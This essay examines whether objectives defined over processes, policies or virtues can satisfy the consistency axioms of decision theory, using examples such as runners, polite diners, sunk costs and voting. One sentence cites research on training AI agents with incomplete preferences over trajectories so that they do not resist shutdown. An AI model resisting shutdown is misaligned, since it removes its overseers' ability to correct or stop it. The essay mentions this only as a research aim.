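# Whether objectives defined over processes or virtues can be coherent bases for decisions

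## What an objective can be defined over

An objective is the standard by which an agent ranks the things it might do or bring about. Normative decision theory sets consistency conditions that an agent's preferences must meet for the agent to count as rational, whatever it wants. According to *Valuing Processes* (2007), conventional economic theory assumes that people care only about ultimate outcomes and not about the processes that lead to them. But many people also seem to care about winning fairly, or about being someone who keeps promises even to their own disadvantage, and it is not obvious whether such preferences can meet the consistency conditions.

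An athlete may badly want to win a race but still prefer losing to winning by doping. Her preferences are consistent if they take into account how the result came about, since she puts a clean win first, a clean loss second and a doped win third. If only results count, her preferences look contradictory, because she puts winning above losing and also losing above winning. So whether she has made a mistake in reasoning depends on what her preferences are about. A critic who holds that a gold medal is the same however she won it will call her confused, while a more sympathetic observer will say that she has a different objective from an athlete who wants only the medal.

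In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argued that preferences may be sensitive to the process of choosing, including who chooses. Sen calls the final result of a choice, apart from how it came about, a culmination outcome. A comprehensive outcome is that result together with the process that produced it. The notation (x, a) stands for result x reached by process a, so (gold, clean) and (gold, doped) are the same culmination outcome but different comprehensive outcomes. An outcome objective is a ranking that depends only on culmination outcomes. A process objective can rank two cases with the same culmination outcome differently because the agent reached them by different processes. A virtue objective is a process objective whose standard is a character trait, such as honesty, that the agent shows in acting.

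### Preferences, choices and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of choosing between holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. This section uses the same example to explain most of the basic vocabulary.

A preference relation compares options in pairs. A traveller weakly prefers Cardiff to Bangkok if she finds Cardiff at least as good, and she is indifferent if she weakly prefers each to the other. Her preferences are complete if they cover every pair. If she cannot rank Amsterdam against Cardiff and does not find them equally good, her preferences are incomplete. Her preferences are transitive if, whenever she finds Cardiff at least as good as Bangkok and Bangkok at least as good as Amsterdam, she also finds Cardiff at least as good as Amsterdam. Complete and transitive preferences rank all the options, possibly with ties. A utility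 function represents this ranking by giving better options higher numbers and tied options the same number. At this stage only the order of the numbers matters, so 0, 1 and 2 work as well as 0, 1 and 50.

Other people can observe an agent's choices but not her preferences, which are attitudes. A choice function specifies what she chooses from each menu of available options. For example, she might choose Cardiff from a menu of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, and Bangkok when Cardiff is sold out. The usual consistency test for choices is the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). It requires that an agent who chooses x when y is available never chooses y and rejects x when both are available. A traveller violates WARP if she chooses Cardiff when the only other option is Bangkok, but chooses Bangkok and rejects Cardiff when Amsterdam is added. An agent who always chooses the best available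 options according to a complete and transitive ranking satisfies WARP, because adding an option does not change the order of the others.

That reasoning assumes that "Cardiff" names the same thing on both menus, and people who care about process may dispute this. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher John Broome makes a similar point about transitivity. In his view, if the context of a choice changes how the agent sees an option, the description of the option should include that change. Otherwise, the ranking should stay the same.

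Decision theorists use lotteries to represent risk. A lottery yields each of several outcomes with a known probability, for example Cardiff with probability 3/4 and Amsterdam with probability 1/4. Its expected utility is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, this lottery has an expected utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. If the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok, then Bangkok's utility is also 3/4. The utilities now show how far apart the options are, as well as their order. One may still multiply all the utilities by the same positive number or add the same number to each (1, 4 and 5 work equally well for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff), but any other change would misdescribe her attitude to risk.

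### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

So far the traveller's expected utilities rest on an assumption, that she values a lottery at the average of its prizes. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when an agent's preferences over lotteries permit that description. There are four axioms:

1. Completeness. For any lotteries A and B, the agent finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A.
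2. Transitivity. If the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A.
3. Continuity. If B lies between A and C in her ranking, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p.
4. Independence. If she finds B at least as good as A, then for any third lottery C and any p, she finds the mixture "B with probability p, otherwise C" at least as good as "A with probability p, otherwise C".

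Let O be a finite set of outcomes. The theorem is that an agent's preferences over all lotteries on O satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on O such that she ranks lotteries by their expected utility under u.

Continuity rules out treating any outcome as so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking. Many people resist this when the outcome is death and the gain is ten dollars, though they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. An athlete with an absolute horror of doping violates continuity if she would rather lose than take a gamble between a clean win and a doped win, however small the chance of the doped win.

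The theorem takes O as given, without specifying what belongs in it. Demski's reference entry on the theorem likewise begins with "some set of outcomes" and builds lotteries from it. The theorem holds whether O contains only medals, medals together with how the athlete won them, or entire careers described day by day. In the encyclopedia's example of lying, the description of every outcome an act might have can include the fact that the act involves a lie. The athlete can therefore satisfy all four axioms, but not with a set O that contains only "win" and "lose".

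The same freedom that accommodates athletes with scruples also accommodates choices that look irrational. Suppose a traveller pays to swap Amsterdam for Bangkok, pays again to swap Bangkok for Cardiff, and pays a third time to get back to Amsterdam. She has wasted her money if she cares only about where she ends up, but if O contains whole itineraries, she may have wanted the round trip. The encyclopedia records the worry that, with enough redescription of outcomes, expected utility theory no longer excludes any behaviour. One reply is to restrict which differences between outcomes an agent may reasonably care about, but that restriction has to come from outside the theorem.

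### Six things an objective can be about

The table lists the main things an objective can rank or grade, roughly from least to most detailed. The right-hand column gives a distinction that each one allows.

| Object | What it contains | A distinction it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | How things stand at the end | Gold and silver |
| History (or trajectory) | The full sequence of states and acts | Gold after a clean season and gold after a doped one |
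| Comprehensive outcome | The result with its process, including who chose and from which options | Running clean with drugs on offer and running clean with none to be had |
| Policy | What the agent does in every situation it may meet | Two clean winners, one of whom would have doped had there been no test |
| Set of policies | A division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable | Any plan that never includes doping, and all the others |
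| Trait of character | A disposition shown in acting | An athlete who refuses drugs out of honesty and one who refuses them out of fear of needles |

The order is only approximate in two places. Whether a comprehensive outcome contains more than a history depends on what the description of a state includes. If each state lists the options open to the agent at that point, the history already shows which ones she turned down. And a set of policies contains no more detail than a single policy. It grades policies more coarsely, by sorting them into acceptable and unacceptable instead of ranking them.

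Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, has defined several of these objects precisely. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as a function from states to acts and a trajectory as a fixed-length sequence of state-act pairs. It then considers three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories. The paper illustrates the need for more than a goal with a small grid that has a goal square and a fire square. The task of reaching the goal as quickly as possible does not distinguish between walking into the fire and standing still forever, since both fail, but an ordering of policies can rank one above the other. An ordering of trajectories can include how the agent reaches a goal, as in the instruction to reach it safely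 within thirty steps or else get to a subgoal within twenty.

Traits are harder to define. *Aligning to Virtues*, an online essay about what values to give AI systems, contrasts a rule against lying with the virtue of honesty. A person can obey the rule and still mislead people, whereas an honest person tries to make sure that others understand her correctly, in ways that vary with the listener. A single trait may therefore fit many policies, and the same policy may come from different traits, as the example of the needle-shy athlete shows.

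### What an agent chooses and what it values

A chess player can choose a complete strategy before the game, with a reply to every move her opponent might make, and care only whether she wins, draws or loses. She is choosing a policy, but she values only final states. An agent can therefore choose among policies without having an objective over policies in any interesting sense, though the two are easy to confuse.

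Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare seventeen ways of writing down an objective, and the comparison makes the difference plain. All seventeen end in a complete and transitive ranking of policies, since policies are what the agent has to choose among. They differ in where the value enters. One of them assigns a number f(ξ) to each history ξ and scores a policy π by the average over the histories it may produce:

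J(π) = E[f(ξ)]

If f depends only on the last state of a finite history, it describes the chess player's objective. If f also depends on the moves, the agent values histories while still choosing policies. The most common formalism, Markov reward, adds up a reward R(s, a, s′) for each step from state s to state s′ by act a, with later rewards usually counting for less. Because the reward can depend on the act, a designer can penalize the agent for every foul, whatever the final score. Even the standard objective in reinforcement learning can therefore include some concern with process.

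Two other formalisms put value on the policy itself. One lets J(π), the value of policy π, be any number. The other, regularised reinforcement learning, takes the usual reward and adds or subtracts a term that depends on the probabilities with which the policy chooses acts. A referee who wants to give each team an equal chance of kicking off has an objective of this sort. If a toss comes up heads, the history of states and acts is the same whether the coin was fair or loaded, so she can't tell from that history whether she got what she wanted.

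The mismatch can also run the other way. Someone deciding on a single act, such as whether to tell a particular lie, may care only about keeping to a policy of honesty. An objective that mentions honesty is also not necessarily a process objective. An official who lies to the press because the lie will make the sport more honest values honesty as an outcome.

A process objective is different from a procedure for thinking. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that the principle of maximizing expected utility specifies which acts an agent should choose, but not how she arrives at them. An agent who puts enough value on obeying orders, or on sticking to her habits, may maximize expected utility with hardly any calculation.

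### Three senses of "coherent"

Writers on these questions call an objective coherent when it meets any of three conditions. The first is that preferences over the objects it is defined over are complete and transitive, so that choices based on them satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). The second is that expected utility can represent those preferences, which requires all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The third is that an agent making a series of choices never ends up worse by her own ranking than she could have. *There are no coherence theorems*, an online essay about arguments concerning advanced AI, states this third condition in terms of domination. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

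An agent can have a consistent ranking without a representation by expected utility. The best-known example is due to the economist Maurice Allais. In one version of it, people choose between $2,400 for sure and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the sure money. Offered a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500, with nothing otherwise, many of the same people go for the $2,500. It is easy to arrange the four options in one complete and transitive order that fits both choices. But no utility function fits them. The first choice requires that

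0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.01 u(0)

and the second requires the reverse. The two choices together violate independence, at least while sums of money are a full description of the outcomes. Someone who counts the disappointment of missing a sure thing as part of the outcome may escape the charge, much as the athlete escaped the charge of contradiction.

An agent can also avoid ending up worse by her own ranking while failing both of the other conditions. The essay's example is a person who prefers neither a Fabergé egg to her long-lost wedding album nor the album to the egg. She still has no preference when a dollar is added to the egg, so she is not indifferent between the two. Her ranking is incomplete, and therefore cannot be represented by expected utility. She could swap the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar, and finish with something strictly worse than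 she started with. She can avoid this by adopting a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg, she then refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. If she knows in advance which trades are coming and can plan ahead, and if her strict preferences are transitive, the policy protects her without requiring her to act against any of them. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up essay, contains a disproof of the general claim that only expected-utility maximizers avoid dominated strategies.

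Some objectives over histories are incomplete by design. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training AI agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, in the hope that the agents will not resist shutdown.

### Coherent and right

An objective can rank options consistently and still be a terrible guide to action. Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* describes a deliberately silly account of preference, on which preferring one prospect to another is just expecting more money from it. Such preferences are automatically transitive and satisfy independence. But an agent who has them should be willing to pay any price for a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin first lands heads on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. The chance of a first head on toss k is 1/2^k and the prize is $2^k, so each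 possible toss adds one dollar to the expected payout, and there is no last toss. The agent would also refuse to pay more for insurance than its expected payout, so insurers would go out of business if everyone had these preferences.

Wedgwood holds that rational choices maximize the expectation of a certain kind of objective goodness, not of utility understood as a measure of preference. Whether or not he is right, how an agent's preferences fit together is a separate question from what it is appropriate to want. The consistency conditions address only the first question, and they are a minimal standard, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says of expected utility theory. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and denies that rationality even requires preferences that can be represented by expected utility.

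The difference between the two questions matters a good deal for process objectives. A second athlete might rank a doped win above a clean one because she enjoys getting away with it. Her ranking of comprehensive outcomes can be complete and transitive, and she can extend it to lotteries without violating any axiom. Both athletes can satisfy the consistency conditions, so if the first athlete's objective is better, it must be for some other reason.

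## Ranking results together with how they come about

A person may rank the same results differently depending on who does the choosing, which Sen calls chooser dependence. In his example, a guest at a garden party can see which chair is the most comfortable. She would be delighted if the host insisted on her having it, but she sits on a harder one when she has to choose for herself. Like the athlete's preferences, hers are consistent once they take the process into account. She ranks being given the comfortable chair first, sitting on a harder one second, and taking the comfortable one herself last.

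Someone who prefers mangoes to apples may likewise refuse to take the last mango from a fruit basket, yet be very pleased if somebody else forces it on her. If the basket had held two mangoes, she would have taken one. Sen calls such preferences menu-dependent, because how she ranks a mango against an apple depends on what else she could have taken.

### Why leave the comfortable chair?

Sen gives four explanations of such behaviour. The guest may want a reputation for being considerate because it will benefit her later. She may think it wrong to keep others from the best seat. She may dislike the looks she would get if she rushed for it. Or she may just be following an established rule of proper behaviour, with no thought of reputation, ethics or embarrassment.

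Not all of these reasons give her a process objective. A guest who cares about her reputation leaves the chair to get a later result, such as more invitations. Embarrassment is a less clear case. Sen takes it to show that even a self-interested person's utility function has to cover the process of choice and its effects on her. But embarrassment is also part of how her afternoon turns out, so a full enough description of the culmination outcome would include it. Suppose she arrives before anyone else, nobody will ever know whether she took the chair, and she won't think about it again. She then has no reason to leave it for the sake of her reputation or to avoid embarrassment. If she still leaves it because taking it would be unfair to the people who come later, she cares about how she gets a seat.

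### How good manners break the consistency axioms

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, write out the fruit basket in a version that Sen had used in 1993, with apples in place of mangoes. Let x be taking nothing, y an apple, and z a second apple just like it. If C(S) is what a polite diner chooses from menu S, then

C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}

When the basket holds two apples, she takes y rather than nothing, but when y is the only apple, she takes nothing. These choices violate WARP. They also violate a weaker axiom, contraction consistency, which requires anyone who chooses an option from a menu to choose it again when other options are removed. No single ranking of x, y and z can therefore explain both choices.

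The diner has made no obvious mistake. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing what the chooser values or is trying to do.

Some choices violate the axioms for reasons unrelated to process, though. In another of Sen's examples, a man accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but stays at home when the acquaintance offers him tea or cocaine. Bossert and Suzumura explain this by distinguishing the items on the menu from their consequences. The man ranks tea in a drug-free house first, staying at home second, tea in a house where people take cocaine third, and cocaine last. Before the offer of cocaine, "tea" could have meant tea in either kind of house, but from the offer he learns that it means tea in a house where people take cocaine. His ranking of results stays the same, while his information about which results to expect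 changes. The diner, by contrast, learns nothing about the first apple from the presence of the second.

Sen's newspaper example is harder to explain in this way. A reader might pick the government's newspaper from a well-stocked newsstand, but refuse to buy it once the government has banned all the others. Even if she knows what is in it, she objects to reading it when it is the only paper allowed.

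### Preferences and prohibitions

The polite diner may prefer taking nothing to taking the last apple, or she may want the apple but obey a rule against taking it. Sen allowed for such rules by letting an agent impose constraints on herself. The agent first narrows the menu S to a permissible subset K(S), then chooses an option from K(S) that she ranks below none of the others. The second step also suits people who must choose before they have settled their preferences, which was Sen's other concern. A donkey that cannot rank two haystacks has no best option, but it prefers both to starving and neither to the other, so it may eat from either.

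Bossert and Suzumura test whether a ranking can explain choices made under a norm. They represent the norm by a list N of pairs (S, w), each of which forbids choosing w from menu S. For the last apple, N contains only the pair ({x, y}, y). An option is admissible on a menu if N does not forbid it there. A ranking explains an agent's choices if, on every menu, she chooses exactly those admissible options that are at least as good as all the other admissible ones. A ranking that puts y first explains the diner's choices. She takes y from the larger menu, where every option is admissible, and x from the smaller one because y is forbidden there, so x does not have to be better than y.

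Their main result for complete and transitive rankings uses chains of revealed comparisons, where x is revealed to be at least as good as y if the agent chooses x from some menu on which y is admissible. A complete and transitive ranking explains her choices if and only if she chooses every admissible option from which chains lead to all the admissible options on the same menu. When N is empty, this is the traditional condition for choices without norms.

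The test is informative only if there is evidence for the norm besides the choices themselves. Bossert and Suzumura do not restrict where norms come from, though they add that they are not recommending every conceivable norm. Suppose a critic writes the norm after watching the agent, and forbids on each menu whatever the agent did not choose. The agent then chooses every admissible option on every menu, so any behaviour would pass the test, because a ranking that treats all options as equally good would explain it.

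It is also easy to get the norm wrong. Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner had earlier proposed a theory in which the agent avoids whichever option she ranks uniquely highest. Bossert and Suzumura object that a diner who prefers apples, choosing between one apple and one orange, would have to take the orange. That would not be polite if everyone else at the table preferred oranges.

A prohibition also leaves no room for trade-offs. If taking the last apple is forbidden, the diner may not take it even if she has not eaten for two days, whereas hunger can outweigh a preference for good manners. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-Based Choice and Context-Dependence*, instead treat manners as one of the agent's reasons. In their framework, she chooses according to the properties that matter to her, which may include how an option relates to its context, such as whether taking this fruit from this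 basket is polite.

### The runner's orderings

Martin Sandbu, in *Valuing Processes*, also puts the concern with process into the agent's preferences. He defines a relation R on pairs, so that (x, a) R (y, b) means that the agent finds result x reached by process a at least as good as result y reached by process b. Take a runner who may win (w) or lose (l), and who may run fairly (f) or cheat (c). Here are two ways for her to rank the four pairs, from best to worst:

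- Overlapping order: (w, f), (w, c), (l, f), (l, c)
- Juxtaposed order: (w, f), (l, f), (w, c), (l, c)

A runner with the overlapping order wants above all to win and prefers a fair win to a dishonest one, while a runner with the juxtaposed order wants above all to run fairly and would rather lose than cheat.

Both orders are complete and transitive, since each is a single list from best to worst. Each also has a utility function that adds a number for the result to a number for the process. If winning counts for 2, running fairly for 1, and losing and cheating for 0, the four pairs score 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the overlapping order. If winning instead counts for 1 and running fairly for 2, the pairs get those scores in the juxtaposed order. The two runners want the same things and differ only in how they weight them.

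Three conditions describe how processes may enter such a ranking:

- Process-indifference. The agent finds (x, a) and (x, b) equally good, for every result x and all processes a and b.
- Process-separability. If (x, a) R (y, a) for some process a, then (x, b) R (y, b) for every process b.
- Weak inter-process consistency. For any two different results x and y, if (x, a) R (y, b) for some processes a and b, then (x, c) R (y, d) for all processes c and d.

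Neither runner is process-indifferent, because both prefer a fair win to a win by cheating. Both have process-separable preferences, because each prefers a fair win to a fair loss and a win by cheating to a loss by cheating. Any utility function that adds a number for the process to a number for the result has this property, because the number for the process cancels out when comparing two results of the same process. Only the overlapping order meets weak inter-process consistency, since it places every win above every loss. The juxtaposed order places a fair win above a fair loss but a win by cheating below a fair loss.

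Suppose a spectator can see who wins but not who cheats. The runner with the juxtaposed order can win or lose a clean race fairly, and she wins. In the next race her rivals are doping, so she can win only by cheating, and she loses. If the spectator knows she could have won both races, he will conclude that she chose winning over losing in the first race and losing over winning in the second. Described only as winning or losing, her choices violate WARP. The runner with the overlapping order would have cheated in the second race, so the spectator would have seen her win both.

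Sandbu shows that, for complete and transitive preferences, choices over results satisfy WARP exactly when the preferences satisfy weak inter-process consistency. The proof is short if any finite collection of pairs can be a menu. If an agent meets the condition and chooses x from a menu that also offers y, she must find some (x, a) at least as good as some (y, b). By the condition, she then finds x at least as good as y whatever processes bring them about. So on any other menu that offers both, y cannot be among the best results unless x is too, and WARP holds. If an agent breaks the condition, she finds some (x, a) at least as good as some (y, b) but, for some other processes, strictly prefers (y, d) to (x, c). She then chooses x from a menu of the first two pairs but chooses y and rejects x from a menu of the other two, which violates WARP.

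The garden-party guest departs further from the standard picture than either runner. She prefers the comfortable chair to the hard one when the host decides where she sits, but prefers the hard one when she decides for herself. Her preferences are not process-separable, so adding a number for the chair to a number for the process cannot represent them. She can still rank all four pairs of chair and process, and a utility function can represent that ranking directly. Her choices alone would not reveal the reversal, because she cannot choose a chair herself and also have the host choose it for her.

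| Agent | Complete and transitive over pairs | Process-separable | Weak inter-process consistency | Process-indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner who cares only about winning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runner with the overlapping order | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Runner with the juxtaposed order | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Garden-party guest | Yes | No | No | No |

### What WARP over results asks of people

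Weak inter-process consistency lets an agent care about process only if she never gives up a better result for it. A shopkeeper violates WARP over sums of money if she would rather make $99.99 honestly than $100 by cheating a customer, but prefers $100 to $99.99 when she earns both honestly. To satisfy weak inter-process consistency, she would have to be unwilling to give up even a cent to avoid cheating, although she could still prefer honesty when the takings were the same.

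Ties make the condition even stricter. Suppose a shopper finds a bought apple exactly as good as a bought pear. Weak inter-process consistency then requires her to find a stolen apple exactly as good as a bought pear and so, by transitivity, exactly as good as a bought apple. If she minds stealing at all, she violates WARP over fruit.

Rationality does not seem to require any of this. The shopkeeper knows what she wants, can rank every pair, and can act on her ranking whatever the menu. Her violation of WARP shows only that she cares about something besides money.

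Process-separability is enough to secure WARP over results when every option on a given menu comes about by the same process. A town might allocate flats by lottery one year and by waiting list the next. If a resident finds a large flat at least as good as a small one under the lottery, separability implies she also does under the waiting list. Her rankings in the two years therefore cannot conflict, even if she thinks lotteries are unfair. The runner with the juxtaposed order violates WARP over results only because her second race offers winning by one process and losing by another.

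The obvious remedy is to apply WARP to pairs instead of results. Both runners then satisfy it, and so does the shopkeeper. But Sandbu warns that WARP loses its content if the objects it applies to are described more and more finely. Suppose the description of each option includes the menu it came from. "An apple from a basket of one" and "an apple from a basket of two" are then different objects, and no object appears on two menus. WARP compares an agent's choices among the same options on different occasions, so there is now nothing to compare, and even somebody who chose fruit by rolling dice would satisfy it. As with expected utility theory, any limit on which differences between options count has to come from outside the axiom.

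### Sunk costs

Sandbu uses sunk costs (costs one can no longer recover) to test when process-separability is a fair demand. Kauppinen, in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, gives the example of someone who paid $120 last week for a ticket to see a band. Tonight someone gives her a ticket for another band she likes much better, and nobody else wants the first ticket. If she had paid for neither, she would go to hear the band she prefers. If she instead goes to the concert she paid for so as not to waste the $120, the payment has reversed her ranking of the two evenings.

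If having paid is part of the process and the concert is the result, she has violated process-separability. The usual advice to ignore sunk costs is therefore advice to satisfy separability, and it seems reasonable here because the money is gone whichever concert she attends, and having spent it does not make the worse band any better. When a process does change the relative value of the results, there is no similar reason to expect their ranking to stay the same.

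Kauppinen argues that consistency alone cannot decide which cases are which. Someone can coherently like the second band better while also preferring "the first band, having used my ticket" to "the second band, having wasted it". If utility merely represents coherent preferences, the worse concert is the rational choice for her. Criticizing her requires a claim about what is valuable. Kauppinen claims that a past investment is a sunk cost if and only if nothing the agent can do, now or later, will make a noteworthy difference to its value for her. Caring about it is then irrational because doing so does her no good.

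Some of Kauppinen's other cases support a different conclusion. Sally, an architecture student, would be equally happy with her school's Classical prize or its Modernist prize. She flips a coin and writes an original thesis on rococo architecture. The Classical judges offer her their prize for it. The Modernist judges also offer her theirs, saying that they saw how hard she worked and have never given it to anyone from her minority group. Sally now prefers the Classical prize. Both prizes would give her the same opportunities, and Kauppinen supposes that she could take a pill to forget how she won, so her preference does not depend on how she expects to feel. Process-separability forbids her past work from breaking a tie between two results, yet it seems reasonable for her to want the prize she won for what she did.

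Kathy, a biologist, has spent nine years on a successful campaign against feeding a company's genetically modified corn to cattle. She can now take a university post or run a lavishly funded laboratory at the same company. She prefers the university, though without her past she might prefer the company. This is weaker evidence against separability, because the two choices also differ in their results. If she joins the company, she must give up her advocacy, and the corn will soon be fed to cattle. Kauppinen replies that anyone who could cause that would have a moral reason not to, and that Kathy also has a self-interested reason, because she would be undoing her own achievement. The argument depends on this second reason, and readers who do not share the intuition that she has it will see only an ordinary concern for cattle.

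Doody, in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, defends even people who act like the concertgoer. In his example, a woman has bought a $100 opera ticket but, on the night, would rather stay at home. She would stay if she had found the ticket in the street, but she feels pressure to go because she paid for it. Losing the money cannot fully explain this pressure. Doody imagines a clerk who changes a $1,000 bill and by mistake hands over nine $100 bills and an opera ticket that looks like a tenth. The customer has also lost $100 and has a ticket, but he would feel no such pressure.

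According to Doody, the difference is that the first ticket-holder bought hers on purpose. If she stays at home, her choices have left her worse off, by her own standards, than other choices would have. Going to the opera lets her tell a more flattering story, in which her choices didn't leave her worse off. Doody thinks it is reasonable for people to care deeply about being able to tell such stories, because they depend on others wanting to cooperate with them. Doody therefore thinks it is not irrational to honour sunk costs for this reason, unless something more important outweighs it.

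This is a plausible account of why people sit through operas they don't want to see, but a less convincing defence of caring about process. Much of the benefit is reputation, which is a later result, and the flattering story works by hiding a bad purchase, whereas Kauppinen's architecture student has nothing to hide. The two philosophers disagree about the ticket because they disagree about what is worth caring about, and checking whether the ticket-holder's preferences are transitive would not settle that.

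The same goes for the runner. Both of her orders above are process-separable, but she might instead think a stolen medal is worse than no medal, and rank the pairs (w, f), (l, f), (l, c), (w, c) from best to worst. Then winning is better than losing if she runs fairly and worse if she cheats. Requiring separability here would mean assuming that cheating doesn't change a medal's worth, which she denies.

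### Valuing a vote or a say

An agent can rank pairs consistently while having no good reason to care about the processes in them. Sandbu therefore also asks how people value processes. They may value a process instrumentally, for the results it tends to bring about, or independently, for its own sake and whatever it leads to. Sandbu adds a third way, dependent non-instrumental valuation, in which a process has value only if it serves to bring about results, but its value is not the value of those results.

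Voting shows why he needs the extra mode. Suppose that a citizen has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and that the better candidate's victory is worth $1,000,000 to her. The instrumental value of her vote is then ten cents, which is less than her bus fare. She votes anyway and says that voting matters to her beyond its effect on the result. But she would not go if officials shredded every ballot uncounted. A critic concludes that she cared only about the effect, which is not worth the fare. On this view, her attitude is self-defeating, because valuing voting apart from its effects means setting aside the only thing that gave it a point.

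The critic can make the same charge about having a voice. An employee may be glad that her manager asked for her views on a new rota even if the rota doesn't change, but she won't be if she finds out that the manager had already printed it before the meeting.

Sandbu answers that something can be a condition of a thing's value without being the source of that value. The shredder example shows that voting has value only if votes can affect the result, but it does not follow that the value consists in the effect. A lifeguard who swims out in a storm is brave only if somebody might need saving, but her bravery is distinct from the life she saves, and she may be just as brave if she arrives too late.

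The shredder is also a poor test because it removes instrumental value and dependent non-instrumental value together. Doubling the electorate is a better test. If that halves the citizen's chance of deciding the election, the instrumental value of her vote falls from ten cents to five, but the value she places on taking part on equal terms in a decision that the votes settle need not change. A citizen who cares as much about voting in the larger election as in the smaller one, and not at all about voting into a shredder, has consistent preferences that neither of the two familiar modes describes.

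Sandbu looks for the source of this value in symbolic and evidential relations between processes and outcomes. A process may symbolize something, as casting a vote can symbolize governing oneself as an equal among others, though it could hardly do so if votes decided nothing. A process may also be evidence of something. A manager who asks for views before deciding on the rota gives some sign that she takes her staff seriously, because she risks hearing a good objection and having to change her plans. Asking afterwards carries no such risk, so it is evidence of very little. In both examples, the process must be able to affect the result in order to symbolize or indicate anything of value.

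This defeats the charge that such attitudes undermine themselves. The critic infers "she values only the effect" from "she would not value voting if it had no effect", but Sandbu has described how the second can be true and the first false. His answer does make processes harder to describe. Voting between two identical candidates has no more point than putting a ballot into a shredder, so the value of voting depends on which results were possible. Someone who values voting in this way will often have menu-dependent preferences, like the newspaper reader, and a pair (x, a) will capture them only if a includes the alternatives to x. Including those alternatives is a step towards describing options so finely that WARP threatens to become empty.

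The evidential explanation also supports process objectives less than the symbolic one does. If the employee values the meeting as evidence of her manager's respect, she wants the respect, which is a result. She could get the same evidence by overhearing a conversation in the corridor. The symbolic explanation does not reduce to a wish for information, but it does not explain why standing for something good should make an act good. Burning an enemy general in effigy stands for victory but does not help win the war. Still, an employee who is already certain of her manager's respect may resent not being asked about the rota. She needs no more evidence, so if her resentment is reasonable, it must be because asking her is part of treating her as someone whose view counts.

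## Axioms that separate caring about outcomes from caring about opportunities

The other options a person could have chosen are a part of the process that is easy to write down. Suzumura and Xu (2001), in *Characterizations of Consequentialism and Nonconsequentialism*, examine preferences over pairs (x, A), where x is the option a person chooses from a menu A. They call the menu an opportunity set and the pair an extended alternative. An extended alternative is a comprehensive outcome that records nothing about the process except the menu.

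Suppose a canteen serves some or all of curry, soup and pie each day. The pair (curry, {curry}) stands for eating curry when nothing else is served, and (curry, {curry, soup, pie}) stands for choosing curry when all three are served. A customer who prefers the second pair values having a choice for its own sake, because she eats the same lunch in both cases.

In symbols, (x, A) ≿ (y, B) means that she finds choosing x from A at least as good as choosing y from B. The symbol ≻ means "better than" and ~ means "exactly as good as". Suzumura and Xu assume that ≿ is complete and transitive, that there are at least three possible outcomes, and that every menu is finite.

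### Seven axioms

1. Independence. Adding the same new option to both menus does not change how two pairs compare. For any z that is in neither A nor B, (x, A) ≿ (y, B) if and only if (x, A ∪ {z}) ≿ (y, B ∪ {z}). (The independence axiom for lotteries is a different condition.)
2. Simple Indifference. If there is exactly one alternative to x, it does not matter what it is. For any y and z other than x, (x, {x, y}) ~ (x, {x, z}).
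3. Local Indifference. For every x, there is at least one larger menu from which choosing x is exactly as good as having x with no choice. That is, (x, A) ~ (x, {x}) for some A other than {x}.
4. Local Strict Monotonicity. For every x, there is at least one larger menu from which choosing x is better than having x with no choice. That is, (x, A) ≻ (x, {x}) for some A.
5. Robustness. Suppose x is better than y when there is no choice, and (x, A) is better than (y, B). Then adding an option to B does not close the gap. If (x, {x}) ≻ (y, {y}) and (x, A) ≻ (y, B), then (x, A) ≻ (y, B ∪ {z}) for any z.
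6. Indifference of No-choice Situations. All outcomes are equally good when there is no choice. For any x and y, (x, {x}) ~ (y, {y}).
7. Simple Preference for Opportunities. Choosing either of two outcomes when both are available is better than having the other with no choice. For any two different outcomes x and y, (x, {x, y}) ≻ (y, {y}).

### Why only the number of options counts

Together, Independence and Simple Indifference imply that (x, A) ~ (x, B) whenever A and B have the same number of options, so for a given outcome, only the menu's size can affect the ranking.

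The proof starts with two menus that differ in a single option, A = D ∪ {a} and B = D ∪ {b}, where D contains x. By Simple Indifference, (x, {x, a}) ~ (x, {x, b}). The other members of D can then be added to both menus one at a time. Each is in neither menu before it is added, so by Independence the two pairs remain equally good. Once all of them have been added, (x, D ∪ {a}) ~ (x, D ∪ {b}).

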